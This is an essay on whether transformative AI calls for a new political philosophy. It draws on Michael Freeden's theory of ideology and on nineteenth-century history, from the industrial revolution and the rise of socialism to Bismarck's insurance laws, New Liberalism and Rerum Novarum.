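# Does transformative AI need a new political philosophy, or can existing traditions absorb it?

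## What would count as a new political philosophy

Liberalism, socialism and conservatism, the main political traditions of the industrial world, took their modern shape between about 1750 and 1850, while factories, growing cities and the French Revolution were remaking Europe. Some writers now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change society as much as industry did, and conclude that people will need a new political philosophy. Others reply that the existing traditions survived industrialization by changing a good deal, and can survive AI in the same way.

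Writers now often compare AI to industrialization. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders call AI the first chance people have had to do cognitive work outside their bodies at scale. The only comparable moment, they say, is the early industrial revolution, when the steam engine did the same for mechanical work. They expect the change to take years if not decades, and they note that most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. Stanford University's *The missing politics of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* starts from the American Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, which left behind the modern presidency and the eight-hour day, and asks where the equivalent politics is today. In *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026), published in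 the socialist magazine International Viewpoint, Dan La Botz uses a smaller precedent, likening the present fight to the one over nuclear energy in the 1950s.

Political philosophers have long taken much of their agenda from events. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the relation between Church and State as a central issue in medieval Europe, and absolute versus constitutional rule as the main argument of the early modern period. The nineteenth century brought the "social question" of how an industrial society should organise its economy and welfare system. If AI changes society as much as industry did, it will almost certainly raise new questions, but these will not necessarily require a new philosophy. Liberals and conservatives answered the social question while remaining liberals and conservatives.

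### Transformative AI

AI on this scale is usually called *transformative AI*. Holden Karnofsky defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the American grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He defined it roughly as AI that brings on "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

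Karnofsky thought this left a lot to judgement, so he added three more concrete tests, and AI that meets any one of them qualifies:

- AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI systems could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
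- A technology built on AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the transition.

AI could be transformative without being conscious or matching people at everything. Machines that replace most workers would raise political questions about income and bargaining power, whereas very good surveillance would raise questions about the state. Anyone who argues that transformative AI will break liberalism should specify which route to transformation they mean.

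Open Philanthropy later found that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it, and partly blamed constant talk of a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compares technological changes of different sizes. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war and diplomacy but had far fewer uses across the economy than electricity, which spread through nearly every sector. The paper ranks the industrial revolution above both because it began the self-sustaining economic growth that continues today, and because measures of world output and war-making capacity both turned sharply upward with it. Karnofsky's definition requires a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so an AI only as important as electricity would fall short.

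As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of those companies' research. More than a billion people use them. Measured against Karnofsky's tests, these systems do a good part of a scientist's work, though people still choose most of the problems and run the laboratories. They do not yet do most of the world's paid work, much of which is physical, and general-purpose robots are still largely in trials. The transition may have begun, but nobody knows how large it will be.

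### Philosophy, ideology, movement, party, policy

People who call for a new political philosophy could be asking for different things. A political philosophy is a reasoned account of what justifies political power and what people owe one another. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) is the standard modern example. An ideology is a set of linked political concepts that a group uses to judge society and guide action, as liberalism is for many people who have never read Rawls. A movement consists of people organised to change policy or society, whether or not they share an ideology. The British campaign for women's votes, for example, included liberals, socialists and conservatives. A party, such as Labour in Britain, seeks office. A policy is a single rule or programme, like the eight-hour day.

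Most of the argument about AI depends on the difference between philosophy and ideology, which Michael Freeden of Oxford has done the most to clarify. Schroeder (2020), in *The Dangerous Myth of Populism as a Thin Ideology*, quotes Freeden's four-part definition. An ideology is a set of ideas, beliefs, opinions and values that shows a recurring pattern. Significant groups hold it. They compete to provide and control plans for public policy, and they aim to justify, contest or change the arrangements of a political community. By this definition, a set of ideas that only a few people hold is not an ideology, however good the ideas are.

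Freeden (2018) argues in *Political Philosophy and Ideology* that philosophers design solutions to public problems, but only ideologies turn them into policy. The difference between the two lies more in how people use a text than in the text itself. Freeden remarks that one can read the same passages of Rawls as inventive philosophy or as the ideology of a small tribe of East Coast academics. So a new philosophy of AI could fill journals for decades without winning over any voters, and a new ideology could spread with very little philosophy in it.

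### How Freeden takes an ideology apart

Freeden sorts the concepts in an ideology by how essential they are to it. Without its *core* concepts, the ideology would no longer be recognisable. *Adjacent* concepts fill out the core and influence the direction it takes. *Peripheral* concepts connect the ideology to particular events and policies. Neill illustrates this with socialism in *Political Ideologies*. Equality and community are almost always in its core. Class has often been important to socialists but is less essential, and economic efficiency is a peripheral aim that only some of them hold.

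How an ideology arranges its concepts matters as much as which concepts it includes. "Equality" can mean equality of opportunity or equality of outcome, and philosophers have never agreed which. Within an ideology, the neighbouring concepts narrow the choice, and adherents fix one meaning for a concept that is open to dispute. Freeden calls this *decontestation*.

Liberty is in the core of liberalism, but Freeden insists that it makes a liberal only when combined with human development and individuality. Combining liberty with unlimited accumulation of property instead produces a noticeably different ideology. Neill lists the positions that liberals have usually added: that people have roughly equal powers of reason, that government should be representative and under law, that markets should be mostly free, and that private property deserves protection. Liberals have moved a long way on markets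 and property in particular. Freeden (2023), in *Ideology*, cites the British left-liberal J. A. Hobson, who argued in 1909 that nobody was free for the full purposes of civilised life without free land, travel, energy and credit, along with security, justice and education. A liberal of 1850 might have taken that for socialism, but Hobson's argument is still about liberty and what a person needs in order to have it.

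This is *absorption*, in which a tradition responds to a new problem by changing its policies or secondary concepts while keeping its core. Freeden writes that events first affect an ideology's periphery and some then affect concepts closer to the core, while the core helps determine which events adherents take up and how they interpret them. His example is terrorism in Europe. Adherents of some ideologies saw it as an attack by alien cultures and wanted to seal borders. Others condemned it just as strongly but looked to its social causes and the plight of refugees.

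Job losses from AI would normally enter at the periphery too, as a dispute over benefits or retraining. They would threaten an ideology's core only if one of its central concepts stopped making sense. Freeden's list of socialism's core concepts includes "activity as labour" alongside equality, sociability and well-being. This suggests that machines that did all the work would threaten socialism's core more directly than liberalism's.

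Nationalism looks different under the same treatment. Open University's *Nationalism, self-determination and secession* reproduces Freeden's five core elements:

- the nation is a key group for defining who people are;
- one's own nation has positive value and a claim on its members' conduct;
- political institutions should give the nation expression;
- place and history do much to determine social identity;
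- people belong to the nation partly through sentiment and emotion.

A reader could accept all five and still not know what the top rate of tax should be. Freeden complains, in a passage Schroeder quotes, that nationalism contains no scheme for distributing scarce and vital goods. Nationalists have to get one from elsewhere, so there are both conservative and socialist nationalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* points out. Freeden calls this kind of ideology *thin* because it has a few core concepts of its own and its followers borrow the rest of their programme from a fuller one. He is a little reluctant to grant nationalism even that much. *Is Nationalism a Distinct Ideology?* (Freeden 1998) concludes that nationalisms mostly embellish and sustain the ideologies that host them.

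A thin ideology can still be powerful. The Open University course suggests that nationalism may be the most potent ideology in existence. Schroeder objects to the habit of calling populism thin, which he thinks has led scholars to treat it as a passing phase. He argues that right-wing populists do have a rule for distributing goods, which is that insiders come first, and that fascism and communism also lacked a long history when they became powerful. His criteria for a full ideology are a comprehensive programme and staying power. These seem reasonable, but nobody can judge staying power early on, so the second is hard to apply to AI doctrines that are only a few years old.

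### A scale of novelty

Freeden does not rank ideologies by how new they are, but his scheme makes it fairly easy to do so.

| Step | What changes | Historical example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New policy inside a tradition | One programme or peripheral concept | Bismarck's sickness insurance of 1883, within conservatism |
| Tradition rebuilt around the same core | Adjacent concepts, and the account of what the core requires | New Liberalism in Britain, around 1900 |
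| Thin ideology | A small new core, with a borrowed programme | Nationalism in the nineteenth century |
| Full ideology with a new core | The core and the programme, including who gets what | Socialism in the early nineteenth century |

New policies and rebuilt traditions both count as absorption. A thin ideology is new, but its followers still take their positions on most of what a government has to decide from liberals, socialists or conservatives. Only a full ideology would support the boldest claim about AI, that it will transform today's politics as industry transformed the politics of 1780.

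A thin ideology can be distinguished from a rebuilt tradition by its central concept, which no older tradition had at its centre. To tell whether an ideology is thin or full, one can ask its supporters about tax, property and health care and see whether their answers come from its own principles. A thin ideology can also become fuller over time. Ecologism, the political thought of the green movement, started out thin, and its followers spent decades developing it.

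The scale probably works better for 1900 than for 2026. Ideological cores used to change more slowly than everything around them, but Freeden argues in his 2023 article that the cores are now becoming less stable too. Many socialists have moved from material equality to equality of opportunity, a position that he finds hard to distinguish from left-liberalism and that some conservatives also endorse in words. If concepts move between traditions this easily, two careful observers could place the same AI doctrine one step apart on the scale.

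### Three readings of the question

Even people who agree on the scale can talk past one another, because "does AI need a new political philosophy?" has three readings.

On the *normative* reading, the question is whether existing principles give wrong answers about AI, or no answers. Only argument about cases can settle that. On the *predictive* reading, the question is whether new doctrines will arise, needed or not, and the evidence comes from history and from what people are already doing. On the *practical* reading, the question is whether somebody has to build a new movement, regardless of whether existing principles are adequate. A liberal, for example, might believe that liberal principles already give good answers about AI companies but that nobody in power is acting on them.

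People often use evidence for one reading of "new political philosophy" to support another. For example, the public unease that Schneier and Sanders report is some reason to expect a movement, but it has no bearing on whether liberal principles are wrong.

Environmental politics shows how much the answers can differ. Freeden notes that people with a green agenda need not reach it through liberalism. Conservatism might be an easier route, since its name refers to conserving things and the precautionary principle suits conservatives well. Liberals such as John Stuart Mill had also made preventing harm a priority. At least two old traditions therefore contained grounds for objecting to ordinary pollution, so the normative answer there looks like no. Greens who hold that nature has value apart from any human interest would disagree, and that belief is a better candidate for a new core concept.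 The predictive answer was clearly yes, because green doctrines and parties appeared anyway. A philosopher who correctly argued in 1960 that Mill's principles covered pollution would have had no reason to expect a Green party in the West German parliament by 1983. The practical answer was probably yes too, since Freeden says liberals put on green colours only recently and calls those colours "plagiarized".

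## 1780 to 1880: industrialisation and the rise of socialism

Of liberalism, conservatism and socialism, only socialism began as a response to the factory. John Locke published his case for natural rights and government by consent in 1689, about eighty years before Richard Arkwright built his first water-powered cotton mill. Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) came out five years after that mill, but the pin factory in its first chapter is a workshop where ten men make pins by hand. Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the founding text of modern conservatism, is about politics in Paris. Liberals and conservatives therefore already had most of their core concepts when they encountered industrialisation, while socialists developed theirs during it.

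The terms "liberal", "conservative" and "socialist" are more recent than the ideas they describe. Spanish constitutionalists called themselves *liberales* around 1810, French royalists launched a paper called *Le Conservateur* in 1818, and followers of the British mill owner Robert Owen were using "socialist" in print by 1827. Industrialisation created at most one of these three ideologies, socialism, although it is commonly said to have created them all, and the French Revolution also helped give rise to socialism.

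### The dual revolution

In *The Age of Revolution* (1962), the historian Eric Hobsbawm called the French Revolution of 1789 and the industrial revolution then under way in Britain the "dual revolution". He thought the British revolution did most to shape the nineteenth century's economy, and the French one most to shape its politics and ideology. This is quite a concession from a Marxist, since Marxists usually explain ideas by economics.

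The effects of political revolution and industrialisation are hard to separate because both spread across Europe within a few decades of each other. In 1796, when France had hardly any factories, Gracchus Babeuf plotted to overthrow the government and hold all property in common. He reasoned that the Revolution had promised equality but established it only in law. Owen came to support common ownership through running a Scottish cotton mill, and had little interest in revolutions or even in votes. So either experience could lead people to common ownership. But Babeuf lacked followers, and factories later created a large class of wage earners with reasons to listen to such ideas. If socialism needed both the political and the industrial revolution, an economic shock from AI might produce less new doctrine on its own than the comparison with industry suggests.

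### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, the son of a German cotton manufacturer, worked in Manchester from 1842 to 1844 and then wrote *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845). He believed that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) argues that he was broadly right about the decades he described. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, while the real wage (what a worker's pay would buy) rose by only 12 per cent. Wages began to catch up around the time Engels published his book, and between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

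Allen explains the pause in wage growth by how saving and investment worked. New machines were of little use without mills, housing and town streets, and employers could not easily substitute workers for capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at about 0.2 for 1810, compared with a common assumption of 1. Demand for capital therefore raised the return on it from around 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Workers saved almost nothing, so the money for investment had to come from capitalists and landowners, who reinvested part of their gains. The stock of capital eventually caught up with the technology, and wages then rose along with productivity. Population growth also mattered, since the pause disappears when Allen runs his model without it.

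Other economic historians dispute these figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, recalculates the rise in output per worker by Allen's method and gets 39 per cent. The 12 per cent rise in wages comes from Charles Feinstein's index, and Crafts notes that Allen's own cost-of-living index gives 18 per cent. Gregory Clark and Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) find a far larger rise in wages. Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal wages?*, use payments to workers hired by the year. Most earlier estimates start from day wages, although nobody knows how many days a year people worked.

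| Great Britain, 1780 to 1840 | Rise |
| --- | --- |
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

On Clark's figures, wages did not lag behind output over the period as a whole. Allen replies that Clark's price index is in some respects worse than Feinstein's, and that even Clark's series shows a weaker pause in wage growth. Crafts also sees no good reason to prefer the two higher wage estimates, so the main disagreement between Crafts and Allen is over who gained. Allen has labour's share of national income falling from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 44 per cent in 1860, while Crafts has it rising slightly, to 60 per cent. The difference comes from prices. Cotton cloth, much of which Britain exported,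 became much cheaper, so wages gained more buying power over the goods British workers made than over the food they ate. In Crafts's account, profits did take a larger share of income, but it came from landlords rather than workers.

Growth in living standards probably did pause, though less sharply than the gap between 46 and 12 per cent suggests. Whether machines moved income from labour to capital is much less certain, and Crafts advises economists who want a precedent for the fear that AI will do so to look elsewhere. Machines also hurt some workers much more than the averages show. Handloom weavers' earnings fell by more than half between about 1805 and the 1830s.

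### Luddites, Ricardo and Owen

Between 1811 and 1816, skilled textile workers in Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire broke machines in the name of a fictional General Ludd. The Nottinghamshire knitters mostly smashed stocking frames, which had been invented more than two hundred years earlier. They objected to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods with untrained labour. Yorkshire cloth finishers attacked newer machinery, after first asking Parliament to enforce the Tudor laws against it. Parliament repealed those laws in 1809, and in 1812 it made frame-breaking a capital crime. The Luddites wanted the old rules restored and did not develop a new ideology.

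David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, had believed that machinery benefited every class. In 1821, as UBS Center's *Rage against the machines* recounts, he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy*, which includes a worked example. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for supporting workers, who produce goods worth £15,000 a year. That replaces the £13,000 and leaves £2,000 in profit. One year he has half the workers build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine and goods worth £7,500 each. After taking his usual £2,000 from the goods, he has £5,500 left to support workers the next year instead of £13,000. His capital and profit are unchanged, but more than half of his workers have lost their jobs.

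Ricardo concluded that workers' fear of machinery was not mere prejudice. He still opposed discouraging the use of machines, because capital would then go abroad and employ nobody in Britain, and he expected most machines to be introduced gradually and paid for out of new savings. He changed an important belief about how markets work but remained a liberal, so this is an early case of an existing tradition absorbing a problem raised by new technology.

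Robert Owen managed the cotton mills at New Lanark from 1800, where he shortened hours, stopped hiring children under ten, opened a school and still made money. He took this as evidence that circumstances form people's characters, so a society that wanted better people had to change their surroundings. By 1817 he was proposing villages of about 1,200 people who would live and work in common. He set one up at New Harmony, Indiana, in 1825, but it broke up within three years. In Britain, co-operative societies and trade unions took up his ideas around 1830. Freeden counts a set of ideas as an ideology only if significant groups hold it, so by his definition British socialism dates from then.

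### Captain Swing and the Reform Act

Farm labourers reacted more violently. Threshing, which separates grain from the husk, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and one horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. From August 1830, labourers across southern and eastern England burned ricks and smashed threshing machines, often after sending letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing". There were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, and the courts passed 252 death sentences.

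Historians have also blamed bad harvests, the poor laws and the enclosure of common land. To find out how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located threshing machines using advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and official farming surveys, then compared those locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 26.1 per cent in parishes with a machine and 13.6 per cent in those without.

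That comparison could mislead, since farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore look for a factor that affected riots only through the spread of machines, and choose soil. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes on clay had about half as many machines as others. They had similar levels of unrest before 1830, but clearly fewer riots that year.

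This is good evidence that the machines caused unrest, but the size of the effect is less certain. By the soil method, each extra machine led to more than six riots, while the average parish had only 0.3. But newspaper advertisements missed most machines. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshers had carried one. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect falls to less than one riot per machine, which is more plausible.

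The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons. Caprettini and Voth treat these two results as suggestive, because the soil method works poorly in smaller samples.

The rioters had no vote and no programme for Parliament, but they may have helped to change Parliament. *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tests this using the general election of spring 1831, which was practically a referendum on parliamentary reform. The Whigs wanted to give the vote to more property owners and seats to the industrial cities, and most Tories wanted neither. Shortly before the election, the Whigs' bill had passed its second reading in the Commons by 302 votes to 301.

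Aidt and Franck compare the number of riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies with the share of seats that Whigs and their Radical allies won there, allowing for earlier results and local conditions. Each additional riot was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the Whig share. Riots more than 50 kilometres away made no clear difference. The riots were also not associated with the Whig share in the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, so it is less likely that rioters simply lived in Whig areas. Aidt and Franck also use walking time from Sevenoaks, where the riots began, to isolate the part of the unrest that spread along the roads, and they find a larger effect.

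Between the two elections the Whig share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 per cent. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of the rise to the riots, although their estimate that the riots alone would have raised the share to 48.1 per cent implies nearer two-fifths. Either figure fits the economists' theory that elites extend the vote to prevent revolution. The political and industrial sides of the dual revolution are again hard to separate here, because voters who saw ricks burning had recently read that the French had overthrown another king.

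The Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831 and gave way only in 1832, after riots in several cities and the King's threat to create new peers. The Act gave the vote to men in the boroughs who occupied property worth £10 a year. Open University's *Parliamentary reform* puts the electorate of England and Wales at about 366,000 before the Act and 650,000 after it, when it included some 18 per cent of adult men. Women could not vote, so the electorate rose from about 5 per cent of all adults to about 9 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is uncertain, and the highest estimates of the old electorate would put it closer to 6.

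According to History of Parliament's *Who could vote?* (2026), at least one existing elector effectively lost the vote under the 1832 Reform Act for every three new borough voters, and the Act was the first to limit the electorate to "male persons". Most men still could not vote fifteen years later. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform*, calculates that at most 20.8 per cent of adult men in England were on the register in 1847, and 7.5 per cent in Ireland.

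### Chartism, the Manifesto and the factory laws

The Reform Act left most working men without the vote, and many of them turned to Chartism, the mass movement of 1838 to 1848 for the People's Charter. The Charter had six demands: votes for all men, a secret ballot, equal constituencies, annual elections, pay for MPs and no property test for candidates. The Commons refused to hear the petition of 1842, though more than three million people had signed it, roughly three times the number who could vote.

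Industrial distress drew crowds to the Chartists' meetings, but a committee of Westminster reformers had already proposed all six points of their programme in 1780. In *Languages of Class* (1983), the historian Gareth Stedman Jones argued that Chartists blamed poverty mostly on a corrupt political monopoly, as eighteenth-century radicals had, and much less on capitalism. Chartism is therefore good evidence on the practical reading of this report's question, because old principles already supported the vote for working men, yet it still took a movement of millions to press for it.

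The *Communist Manifesto*, which Karl Marx and Engels published in February 1848, made a new central argument, that history was a series of class struggles and that industry was creating the class that would abolish private ownership of the means of production. Owen had hoped to persuade the rich, whereas Marx and Engels expected workers to take power themselves. The *Manifesto* found a wide audience only in the 1870s. Some of its immediate demands proved easy to absorb, and liberal and conservative governments later adopted a progressive income tax and free schooling without becoming communist.

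Parliament had meanwhile begun to regulate the factories. In 1819 it barred children under nine from cotton mills but provided no inspectors, and owners widely ignored the law. The Factory Act of 1833 extended the ban to most textile mills, limited children under thirteen to 48 hours a week and provided for four paid inspectors. An Act of 1847 set a ten-hour day for women and for workers under eighteen. Two of the best-known campaigners, Richard Oastler and Lord Ashley, were Tories who thought that the rich had a duty to protect the poor. Liberals who accepted the laws could argue that children were unable to make free contracts, and for a long time Parliament did not limit the hours of adult men. Conservatism and liberalism thus both absorbed factory regulation without socialists in office.

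### Marx's predictions

Marx made three predictions about capitalism that later events can test. The first concerned wages. The *Manifesto* predicted that workers would sink into poverty as industry advanced. In *Capital* (1867), Marx wrote more carefully that the worker's lot must grow worse "be his payment high or low", because machines would keep creating a reserve of unemployed people who weakened everyone else's bargaining position. The prediction in the *Manifesto* failed, as real wages in Britain more than doubled between 1840 and 1900. If the claim in *Capital* is about workers' share of income, it also failed over that period. In Allen's figures, labour's share was back to its late eighteenth-century level by 1900, and in Crafts's it had never fallen much. But Marx also meant the monotony of factory work and the boss's power over the worker, which wage data don't measure.

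Allen thinks Marx was right that faster technical progress would shift income towards capitalists, but didn't foresee that they would invest that income, which eventually raised wages.

Marx's second prediction, that competition would ruin small firms and concentrate production in large ones, was the most accurate. By 1880 John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined around 90 per cent of American oil. But Marx and Engels also expected society to split into two camps, with the small middle class falling into the working class. Shopkeepers and small farmers lasted longer than the two men expected, and large firms hired growing numbers of clerks and managers.

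Marx's third prediction was that crises would worsen and end in revolution. Crises came in 1857, 1866 and 1873, and most severely after 1929. Marx also expected the rate of profit to fall, but in Allen's data the British rate doubled in the early nineteenth century and then held roughly steady until 1914. No leading industrial country had the workers' revolution he expected. The one that succeeded was in 1917 in Russia, where most people were peasants.

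These failures did little to slow Marxism. Its mass parties grew after 1875, when British wages had been rising for a generation. Any new doctrines that AI produces could also spread without being accurate.

### How long it took

The length of the delay depends on the starting date chosen. Arkwright built his mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771, but Allen dates the new industries' first effects on the national economy to after 1800.

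| Event | Date | Decades after the first mill | Decades after 1800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Socialist" in print | 1827 | 6 | 3 |
| Factory Act with inspectors | 1833 | 6 | 3 |
| Wages begin to keep pace with output | about 1840 | 7 | 4 |
| *Communist Manifesto* | 1848 | 8 | 5 |
| Vote for male householders in towns | 1867 | 10 | 7 |

Doctrine and reform both came roughly three decades after the economic shock became large. Workers took about four decades more to gain political power. The word "socialist" appeared in 1827, 56 years after the cotton mill at Cromford was founded, and Parliament gave the vote to ordinary male householders in the towns in 1867, 96 years after the mill's founding.

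## 1880 to 1945: how older traditions were rebuilt, and what was new

By 1880 wages in Britain had been rising for a generation. But workers anywhere in Europe who fell ill, lost a hand in a machine or grew too old to work could usually count only on family, a savings club or poor relief. Over the next thirty years conservatives, liberals, socialists and the Catholic Church all decided that this was not good enough, and each changed a different concept to reach that conclusion.

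| Tradition | What its adherents kept | What they changed | Laws that followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German conservatism | Monarchy, social order | Care for the poor became a legal claim | Insurance laws of 1883, 1884 and 1889 |
| Marxist socialism | Equality, community | Democracy replaced revolution as the route | Germany's eight-hour day, 1918 |
| British liberalism | Individual liberty | Liberty came to include the means to use it | Budget of 1909, National Insurance of 1911 |
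| Catholic social teaching | Private property, harmony between classes | A freely agreed wage could still be unjust | Early minimum wages, indirectly |

### Bismarck's insurance laws

Otto von Bismarck, Germany's conservative chancellor, first tried to repress the socialists. His Anti-Socialist Law of 1878 outlawed the Social Democratic Party, though its members could still sit in the Reichstag, the national parliament. In November 1881 he read the Reichstag Kaiser Wilhelm I's *Royal Proclamation on Social Policy*. Wilhelm wanted to combine the repression with help for workers, and declared that the old and disabled had a claim to more state care.

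Three laws followed. Sickness insurance (1883) gave workers medical treatment and half their normal earnings for up to thirteen weeks. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Health insurance!*, workers paid two-thirds of the cost and employers one-third. Employers alone paid for accident insurance (1884), and the law of 1889 added disability pensions and an old-age pension from age 70.

The accident bill passed only at the third attempt. Ludwig Bamberger, a liberal banker, called it a "socialist fad" and thought compulsory insurance incompatible with freedom. Bismarck replied in March 1884 in a *Reichstag Speech on the Law for Workers' Compensation*. He said that if this was socialism, then so was every poor law and the abolition of serfdom in Prussia, when the state took land from its owners and gave it to their tenants. He added that nobody had any use for "the freedom to starve". He also thought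 it unjust to stop workers from defending themselves and then do nothing about their grievances.

Bismarck was still arguing as a conservative. He wanted social peace under a monarchy, believed parliament should be able to veto laws but not rule, and drew on the old idea that rulers must look after the weak. He changed the form of that duty by letting insured workers claim payment by right instead of asking for relief as paupers. Undercutting the socialists was one of several motives. *Problem Pressure*, a study of how the social insurance laws came about, also lists loopholes in employers' liability law and the failings of poor relief. Most parties accepted social insurance in principle and objected mainly to Bismarck's centralised version.

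The insurance probably saved lives. In *Bismarck's Health Insurance and the Mortality Decline*, Bauernschuster, Driva and Hornung (2020) compare blue-collar workers, who were eligible, with public servants, who were not. They estimate that the insurance reduced the workers' mortality by about 9 per cent by 1900, roughly a third of the total decline.

Bismarck's social insurance did not weaken socialism as he had intended. Research from the Berlin School of Economics found that the Social Democrats gained most in constituencies with the most newly insured workers. The effect was large enough to explain most of the party's rise between the elections of 1881 and 1884, and Bismarck's allies lost votes in the same places. The Social Democrats had voted against the sickness insurance law, but they then put a lot of work into the insurance funds that workers ran themselves, and took more moderate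 positions. By 1912 they were the largest party in the Reichstag, with about 35 per cent of the vote.

### Bernstein's revision of Marxism

The programme the Social Democrats adopted at Erfurt in 1891 had two halves that did not fit together. In the first, Karl Kautsky repeated Marx's predictions of a ruined middle class and a final crisis. In the second, Eduard Bernstein listed reforms to demand from the existing state, such as an eight-hour day and free medical care. A party that expected capitalism to collapse soon had little reason to spend time on those reforms.

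Bernstein gave up the first half in *Evolutionary Socialism*, published in German in 1899 and in English in 1909. He denied that the bourgeois economy was about to collapse or that socialists should plan their tactics around a catastrophe. In his view, the number of property owners was growing, the middle class had not disappeared, and workers were gaining rights through the ballot. He still wanted workers to win political power, but expected them to do it through elections and to move toward socialism gradually.

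In *Reform or Revolution*, Luxemburg (1900) quoted Eduard Bernstein's most famous line: "The Final goal, no matter what it is, is nothing; the movement is everything." She replied that only the final goal distinguished Social Democrats from ordinary democratic reformers.

The two were arguing about what is core to socialism. Bernstein had stopped being a socialist if the core includes abolishing capitalism, but if it is equality and community, as in Neill's account, he was still a socialist and had changed his theory of how to achieve them. The second reading seems better, because Robert Owen had no theory of revolution either and is generally considered a socialist.

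The Social Democratic Party condemned Bernstein's "revisionism" in 1903 but in practice continued to act much as he advised. When the German monarchy fell in November 1918, Social Democrats took office and introduced the eight-hour day and votes for women within weeks.

### New Liberalism

British liberals had a different problem, because many of them saw freedom of contract as a liberal principle, yet since 1833 Parliament had passed factory, education and health laws that limited what people could agree to.

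The Oxford philosopher T. H. Green argued in his 1881 lecture *Liberal Legislation and Freedom of Contract* that such laws increased freedom. By freedom he meant everyone's power to make the best of themselves, which takes more than an absence of restraint. He pointed out that everyone already accepted some limit on free contract, since nobody disputed that a contract to become a slave is void. He also argued that labour differs from other goods because workers cannot separate it from their bodies, so someone who agrees to work in an unventilated factory is selling their health along with their time. Green extended the point to schooling, arguing that a lack of basic education crippled people in modern society as badly as the loss of a limb.

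Green wanted the state to maintain the conditions in which people could develop, but he did not think the state could make them good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green*, he also left in place private property, markets, democratic government and civil liberties, among other things.

The sociologist L. T. Hobhouse took this further in *Liberalism* (1911). He argued that if most employers in a trade want to shorten hours and one refuses, that employer can undercut the others and in practice force long hours on all of them, so a law that restrains him makes the rest freer. He also argued that individual workers do not control the market and cannot be responsible for its slumps, so they have a right to work and to a living wage that is as valid as the right to property. Finally, he argued that a site in a growing city gains value because of the community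 around it, so the community may tax the gain.

David Lloyd George, the Liberal chancellor of the exchequer, put some of this into law. His budget of 1909 raised taxes on high incomes and put a 20 per cent tax on increases in land value, to pay for battleships and the new old-age pensions. The House of Lords rejected it and gave way only after a general election. Lloyd George had visited Germany to study its insurance system, and the National Insurance Act of 1911 copied a good deal from it. The act provided sickness insurance for most manual workers, and unemployment insurance for about 2.25 million people in trades such as shipbuilding. Germany had no national unemployment insurance until 1927.

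Some liberals thought this was no longer liberalism. In *The Man versus the State* (1884), the philosopher Herbert Spencer had already complained that most supposed Liberals were "Tories of a new type", because they had forgotten that liberals used to remove restrictions. Isaiah Berlin later raised the more serious worry that if freedom means developing one's better self, a government can claim to free people while overruling them. Green and Hobhouse had partly answered this by arguing that compulsion cannot form character, so the state should only provide the conditions for it. They gave a new account of what liberty requires, but liberty remained the reason for everything they proposed, so New Liberalism is a fairly clear case of absorption.

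### *Rerum Novarum*

In *Rerum Novarum* (1891), a letter to the world's Catholic bishops, Pope Leo XIII blamed the misery of workers on greedy employers, unchecked competition and the abolition of the guilds, which nothing had replaced. He opposed socialism just as firmly, arguing that people had a natural right to property and that workers who saved their wages to buy land would be among the first to suffer if the state took it over.

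Leo's most original passage argues that an employer can pay the agreed wage and still act unjustly, which many people at the time denied. Leo accepted that paying the agreed wage would be enough if labour were only *personal*, since people may choose to work for little or nothing. But he argued that labour is also *necessary*, because the poor can stay alive only by working, and staying alive is a duty. He concluded that workers who accept less than a frugal person needs to live on, because they fear something worse, are victims of force. Ten years earlier, Green had argued for much the same limit on freedom of contract from quite different premises.

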